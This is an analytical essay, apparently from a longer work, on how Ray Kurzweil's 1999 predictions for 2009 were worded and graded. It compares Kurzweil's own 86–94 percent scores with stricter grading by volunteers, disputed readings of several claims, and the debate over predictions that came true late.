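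The trend in computing did much better on the same test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine fifty years of technological civilisation in which computing did not improve exponentially. The test relies on judgments about what could have happened, so it isn't conclusive, but it separates the stronger part of Kurzweil's case from the weaker. It also works on the chapter's social claims. It is easy to imagine that people in 2009 could have had exactly the chips Kurzweil expected and still kept typing.

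Armstrong and colleagues wrote that Kurzweil relied on his own expert judgement to predict how technology would enter society. They advised readers to pay more attention to his model than to that judgement, because experts are often better at building models than at making predictions. The narrower law that Kurzweil stated in 2010 can forecast the price of computing or the capacity of a memory chip, but not which project, company or technical standard will succeed. Most claims about daily life depend on that kind of success.

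His judgement also tended to be optimistic. He usually considers what a technology could do for its users, and seldom whether anyone would sell it in that form. The chapter describes the talking programs that handle purchases as "quite responsive and precise". But a company that replaced its telephone staff with such a program could just as easily accept worse service to save money.

In Kurzweil's favour, there is no curve for social habits, so any forecaster would have had to use judgement. He had more relevant experience than most, and he did not assume that people would adopt everything that was possible. For example, he expected services that store people's files centrally, but thought most people would prefer to keep private information under their own control. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had "some impressive ability" to project the effects of technology, partly because many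 of his predictions were so specific. But the example they quote, about harvesting idle computers, is one of the three predictions about computing power.

### Loose wording and how to tighten it

Kurzweil had no data on how many people would use each product, and he mostly avoided giving numbers. The table sorts his loose wording into seven kinds. The last column gives example versions that someone could have graded, with invented thresholds.

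| Kind of wording | Kurzweil's words | A version that could have been graded |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency word with no share | Students "typically have a computer of their own" | At least 60 percent of American pupils aged 6 to 17 have a computer that nobody else uses |
| Trend with no end point | "Cables are disappearing" | At least half of the desktop computers sold in the United States in 2009 come with a wireless keyboard and mouse |
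| Emergence | "Household robots have emerged, but are not yet fully accepted" | Between 1 and 10 percent of American households own a robot that cleans floors or does other housework |
| State of opinion | "a growing perception" that disabilities need not be handicaps; "serious speculation" about conscious computers | The share of American adults who agree that blindness need not be a handicap rises by ten percentage points between identical surveys in 1999 and 2009 |
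| Undefined noun | "Intelligent courseware has emerged as a common means of learning" | A quarter of American primary schools use software that chooses each pupil's next exercise from earlier answers |
| No country or population | "Most users have servers in their homes and offices" | Half of American households with internet access own a separate machine that stores files for their other computers |
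| Compound claim | Reading machines for the blind are "very small, inexpensive, palm-sized devices" that read books and signs | Three claims: a reading machine weighs under 300 grams; it costs under $500; it reads both a page of a novel and a street sign aloud |

Frequency words are probably the most common kind of vague wording in the predictions. "Routinely" appears eleven times under the first four headings alone. It could mean that most people do something, or that the people who do it no longer find it remarkable. A prediction that children "routinely" read with speech software could refer to nine in ten children or to a small group with reading difficulties.

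A claim that something has emerged is even harder to get wrong. Robots have arguably emerged once a single household robot is on sale, and they are "not yet fully accepted" until almost everyone is happy to have one, so nearly any state of the market in between would fit. Claims about opinion are hard to test because a grader can always find some supporting evidence. Some philosophers are always speculating seriously about conscious machines, and some already were in 1999.

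Many sentences belong to several kinds at once. The one about courseware has an undefined noun, uses the words "emerged" and "common", and does not name a country. To test it, a grader would have to decide what counts as intelligent courseware, how widespread it must be to count as common, and which country's schools to look at. Two careful graders could choose differently and both be faithful to the text.

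Instead of using loose wording, Kurzweil could have given a range or said which claims he was least sure of. One could still defend the loose wording as honest, because he had no basis for choosing 60 percent over 40, and a precise threshold would have suggested knowledge he didn't have.

### The sharp claims

A few sentences about business are much more exact. One is "At least half of all transactions are conducted online", which has a threshold and takes its date from the chapter's title. A grader still has to decide whether to count transactions or add up their value, and whether to include trade between companies. Kurzweil had seen how much including that trade could matter. In chapter eight he cites a US Commerce Department forecast that online commerce would pass $300 billion by 2000, and industry reports that put it at around $1 trillion with business-to-business trade included. The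 claim is still far easier to test than one with "commonly" in it, because some results would plainly make it false.

Kurzweil also predicts that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line" will have passed a trillion dollars in market value by 2009. The line is the old boundary between Pennsylvania and Maryland, at a latitude of about 39.7 degrees, so the description works only if one extends it across the country. He gives no calculation for the trillion-dollar figure. He hints at which company he means in chapter eight, where he says the strong economy owes more to the Bill in "the west coast Washington", meaning Bill Gates of Microsoft, than to President Clinton.

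No American company was worth a trillion dollars in 2009. Apple became the first in August 2018, but its headquarters in Cupertino, California, are at about 37 degrees north, south of the line. Amazon, in Seattle, was the first to fit the description when it passed a trillion during trading on September 4, 2018, almost nine years late. Amazon did not close above that value until 2020, so by closing prices the first was Microsoft, in April 2019.

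## How the wording shaped the grading

The sentence about the trillion-dollar company is one of the easiest in the chapter to check. For most of the others, a grader has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins, what words such as "commonly" mean, and how late a prediction can come true and still count. Kurzweil and his critics made these choices differently, and their scores for the same thirteen pages range from 30 to 94 percent.

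### Counting the predictions

In January 2010, Michael Anissimov, who wrote for the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven predictions for 2009 that he thought were wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions and that singling out seven was unfair. His objection was reasonable because a list of errors doesn't show how common errors are, but it didn't show that the seven predictions were right. IEEE Spectrum later printed the totals from his reply. Kurzweil was still writing the prediction-by-prediction analysis behind those totals, and in the October version he counted 147 predictions.

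| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct (true within a few years) | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong | 3, including two "about 10 years off" | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 94 percent | 86 percent |

Kurzweil does not explain the new count in his October overview. He most likely divided the text more finely once he went through it line by line. That alone can't explain why the number of "partially correct" predictions rose from 3 to 17, because finer splitting should reduce that number by turning a half-right sentence into one right prediction and one wrong one. He had probably also become stricter, or had left some doubtful sentences out in January.

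Kurzweil also split the text into predictions inconsistently. The chapter's first claim about 2009 is that people mainly use portable computers, which have become much lighter and thinner. He counted this sentence as two predictions and graded both correct. In the next sentence, personal computers come in many sizes and shapes "and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted that as one prediction, so a single "correct" covered both the undisputed claim about sizes and shapes and the claim about clothing and jewelry, which many people dispute. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, remarked in his IEEE Spectrum article that nobody would have disagreed if Kurzweil had stopped at "shapes".

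Outside graders split the chapter into 172 statements, which allowed a failed forecast to earn partial credit. Stuart Armstrong published their results on LessWrong in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). In the comments, one grader described marking "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" false and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" true, so a failed forecast about roads scored one out of two. Another commenter defended the split, arguing that "A, though B" asserts both A and B. A third replied that the second statement adds almost nothing, because anyone who predicts intelligent roads mainly for long journeys has already implied that local ones will stay ordinary. The third commenter has the better case, since a prediction that local roads would not change was of little use to anyone in 1999.

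Splitting predictions into many small claims can also lower a forecaster's score. Many of the chapter's claims depend on speech recognition, so a grader who splits them finely counts the same failure many times. A commenter on *Disappointment in the Future*, a LessWrong post that lists Kurzweil's predictions, noticed that quite a number of the wrong ones depended on speech recognition.

Some of Kurzweil's restatements also differ from the chapter. In the chapter, most users have servers at home and in the office that hold their software, documents, music, movies and virtual-reality environments. The October review omits virtual-reality environments, which few people kept in 2009, so this version is easier to satisfy. Kurzweil graded it correct by treating almost anything that stores files as a server, including a person's main desktop or notebook computer, a digital video recorder and an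 Apple TV.

### Four disputed sentences

Kurzweil and his critics mostly agreed about which products existed in 2009. They disagreed about whether those products were what the chapter had described.

| Claim for 2009 | Reading that makes it false | Reading Kurzweil used |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | Ordinary clothes and jewelry have computers built into them | People carry devices in pockets, hang them from belts and wear iPods on their sleeves |
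| "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" | Portable computers are laptops | They also include phones, music players, cameras and game players |
| Three-dimensional chips are "commonly used" | They are common across the chip market | They are common in certain kinds of chip |
| Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" | Many people use them, in many languages | Translation apps are on sale and popular |

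On clothing and jewelry, Kurzweil's wording supports the critics. Newsweek had marked the claim false, and Kurzweil objected, in a reply reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*, that the portable computers of the 1990s were large, heavy devices that people carried under an arm. Computers had indeed shrunk a lot since then, but a phone in a shirt pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Kurzweil seems to have noticed the difficulty. In the overview of his October review, computers are "embedded in shirt pockets", and a few pages later they are "commonly found" there. He gives examples of real embedding, such as an Adidas running shoe with a sensor in the heel and a processor in the sole, but doesn't indicate that many people wore them. His best evidence is a market researcher's figure of about 500 million processors going into wearable products in 2009, though a processor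 in a hearing aid is hard to describe as a personal computer in someone's jewelry.

Kurzweil does better on keyboards. The preceding sentences in the chapter describe small computers on and around the body that handle calls, monitor health and give directions. Phones clearly belong in that group, and most phones in 2009 had no full alphabetic keyboard. He also added cameras and music players, but he didn't need them, and most of them did none of those things.

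However, he doesn't define portable computers consistently. To show that people mainly use them, he cites sales figures in which laptops narrowly overtook desktops in the third quarter of 2008. Nearly every laptop had a keyboard, so to show that most portable computers lack one, he also counts phones and cameras. He says that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction, which is true only if the phones of the 1990s don't count. The prediction still comes true if the broad definition applies to both dates, but it describes a much smaller change.

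Kurzweil narrowed his claim about chips during 2010. In January he wrote that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today are in fact 3D chips". By October he claimed this only for image sensors and for MEMS, microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors. Rennie agreed that image sensors and some memory chips used stacked circuits, but he called the technology a niche. He cited a 2008 market survey projecting that three-dimensional devices would still make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest in 2015. Kurzweil's own review includes a similar forecast of 6 percent by 2015 for one leading type. The words "commonly used" could just about describe a part found in many phone cameras, but most readers would take the prediction to be about chips in general, and in that sense it was wrong.

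The prediction about translating telephones is the clearest case against him. In his overview, he first describes the disputed prediction as one about the technology's "existence", then says he predicted that it would be common but not "ubiquitous". He leaves out the prediction's phrase "for many language pairs". The two products he dates to 2009 translated Arabic and Spanish. He says one of them, Jibbigo, topped the iPhone chart in Japan, but he dates its Japanese version to 2010. He concedes that "one could argue how 'common'" the use of such software was.

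A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil says "common" for anything commercially available and "typical" for anything unsurprising. That fits most of these defences, as well as Kurzweil's grade of "essentially correct" for the claim that people typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil got close to a dozen by including the equipment on a person's desk, and expected to pass it soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

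Sometimes a literal reading favours Kurzweil. Critics marked his forecast of displays that project images into the eye as false, and he answered, correctly, that he had never said they would be common. The US Army was using such displays. Rennie complained that Kurzweil relied on exact wording in cases like this one but accused critics of "myopic interpretations" when exact wording went against him.

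### How late a prediction can be

The grade "essentially correct" depends on Kurzweil's argument that his predictions applied to decades, which the wording "It is now 2009" does not support. In chapter six he allows himself a smaller margin of a "year or two", but he is writing there about computing power, not about how people live. That margin would cover most of the predictions he graded "essentially correct", which he described as likely to come true "in the next year or couple of years", but not the supercomputer forecast, because IBM expected its 20-petaflop machine to start work in 2012.

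He was also relaxed about dates when choosing evidence. He says his "entirely correct" grades apply as of the end of 2009, but his example of a thinner, lighter laptop is Apple's 2010 MacBook Air. This probably didn't change the grade, as there were already plenty of thin laptops in 2009.

Kurzweil's best defence is that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, or for ever, rather than by a few years. He illustrates this with a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, a computing pioneer, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor should win the money in that case, but he asks whose vision of the future would have been right. It would be hard to argue that it was Kapor's.

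The argument works much less well for 2009. Four years is a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead, but it is more than a third of the time between 1998 and 2009. Not all experts in 1998 expected a long wait, either. Kurzweil defended his record again in 2012, after Alex Knapp's critical review in Forbes. *Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*, a news report on the exchange, quotes him as saying that ideas such as self-driving cars "were considered crazy and centuries away". But his predictions about self-steering roads and translating telephones followed the industry's own plans, and their error was in the timetable. He had also said that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he could hardly treat the date as a minor detail.

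The grade for Kurzweil's speech translation prediction can depend on when it is graded. According to Kurzweil, no translating telephone was commercially available as of June 2009, and the first apps appeared over the following months. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that using translation apps in ordinary conversation had come true only "within the last few years". In 2025, Apple and Google both introduced phone features that translate calls aloud while people are speaking. A strict grader would mark the prediction false for 2009, even allowing two extra years. Someone grading the same sentence today could reasonably mark it true, though the availability of these features doesn't show how many people use them.

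If graders accept predictions that come true late, the score can only go up. The chapter also includes claims that something has not happened yet, such as that nanoengineering is not considered a practical technology. These become false when the technology succeeds, but a grader who marked one correct for 2009 is unlikely to change the grade later. A longer horizon did not help Kurzweil when graders held him to the date. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they rated more than half of his predictions strongly wrong.

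The date defence also affects his total less than the space he gives it would suggest. If the 12 "essentially correct" predictions are not counted as correct, his October score falls from 86 to 78 percent. Most of the gap between his score and those of other graders must therefore have another cause.

### The volunteers' grades

Armstrong first graded ten predictions picked at random. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Because one person's judgment is unreliable, he then asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered and nine graded predictions. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and went as far down the list as they liked. The least active graded 10 and the most active graded all 172, for a total of 531 assessments.

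| Grade | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27 percent |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15 percent |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11 percent |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14 percent |
| False | 172 | 32 percent |

The two "true" grades together make up about 43 percent of the assessments, half the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself. Armstrong and colleagues thought better of his forecasts than of his self-assessment, which they took as a sign that he did not use feedback well.

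A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher. It judged 30 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues gave this result less weight because the Youtopia graders chose which predictions to work on.

*Assessing Kurzweil* gives the grading instructions in full, and they explain a good deal of the difference from Kurzweil's score. Graders were to give him until 2011, so they did not penalize him for missing by a year. They were also told not to mark down trivial predictions. But the instructions were strict about vague wording. A grader had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by "routinely" or "most", and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. Graders were to give ambiguous statements no "benefit of the doubt". With jewelry and servers, Kurzweil instead started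 from the products of 2009 and looked for a sense in which his words fitted them. The volunteers' rule is better for judging a forecast, because people have to use forecasts before they know what happens. But under it, a forecaster who writes loosely will lose points for claims that a more generous reader would accept.

The volunteers gave a plain "true" or "false" in 59 percent of their assessments and were unable to decide in only 11 percent. Readers who settled on a prediction's meaning in advance could usually test it. Rennie charged that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable", but this describes Kurzweil's defences better than the chapter, since the loopholes mostly appeared when he chose the meaning afterwards. Kurzweil objected to Rennie's article and emphasised the word "foolproof", which an editor had added by mistake.

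It is less clear how far the volunteers agreed with one another. Armstrong showed that averaging by person, so that the busiest grader did not dominate, moved the totals by only about one percentage point. But two people can each mark 43 percent of the statements true without picking the same ones. One commenter's first impression from the raw data was that the Youtopia graders agreed fairly well on the 33 statements that had a second opinion, and that the nine original volunteers agreed less. With about three assessments per statement, the overall rate is more trustworthy than the grade for any one statement.

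Other commenters questioned whether the graders knew enough. A grader who had never heard of a niche product might mark a true prediction false, and Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread the product was. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing whether they changed their minds. That would have been a useful test, particularly for claims that required only that a product exist. It would have helped less with claims containing "commonly", because whether a product existed was rarely the issue there.

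The most serious objection was that there was nothing to compare the score with. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance, and a reader asked what the chance rate was and how he had calculated it. There is no good answer, because the predictions vary so much in difficulty. Commenters could not agree on whether it had been obvious in 1999 that China would become "a powerful economic player", given that it already had the world's seventh-largest economy. Luu compared several forecasters in *Futurist predictions* and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, partly blaming Kurzweil's habit of "rounding up" facts in his own favour.

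One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested using a psychic's book of predictions from 1998 as a control group. Another suggested asking ordinary people in advance which of Kurzweil's forecasts they believed, then checking whether he did better than they did. A third had done roughly this in high school, reading Kurzweil's book when it came out and marking which predictions seemed right in the margins of a copy that was probably still at the reader's old home.
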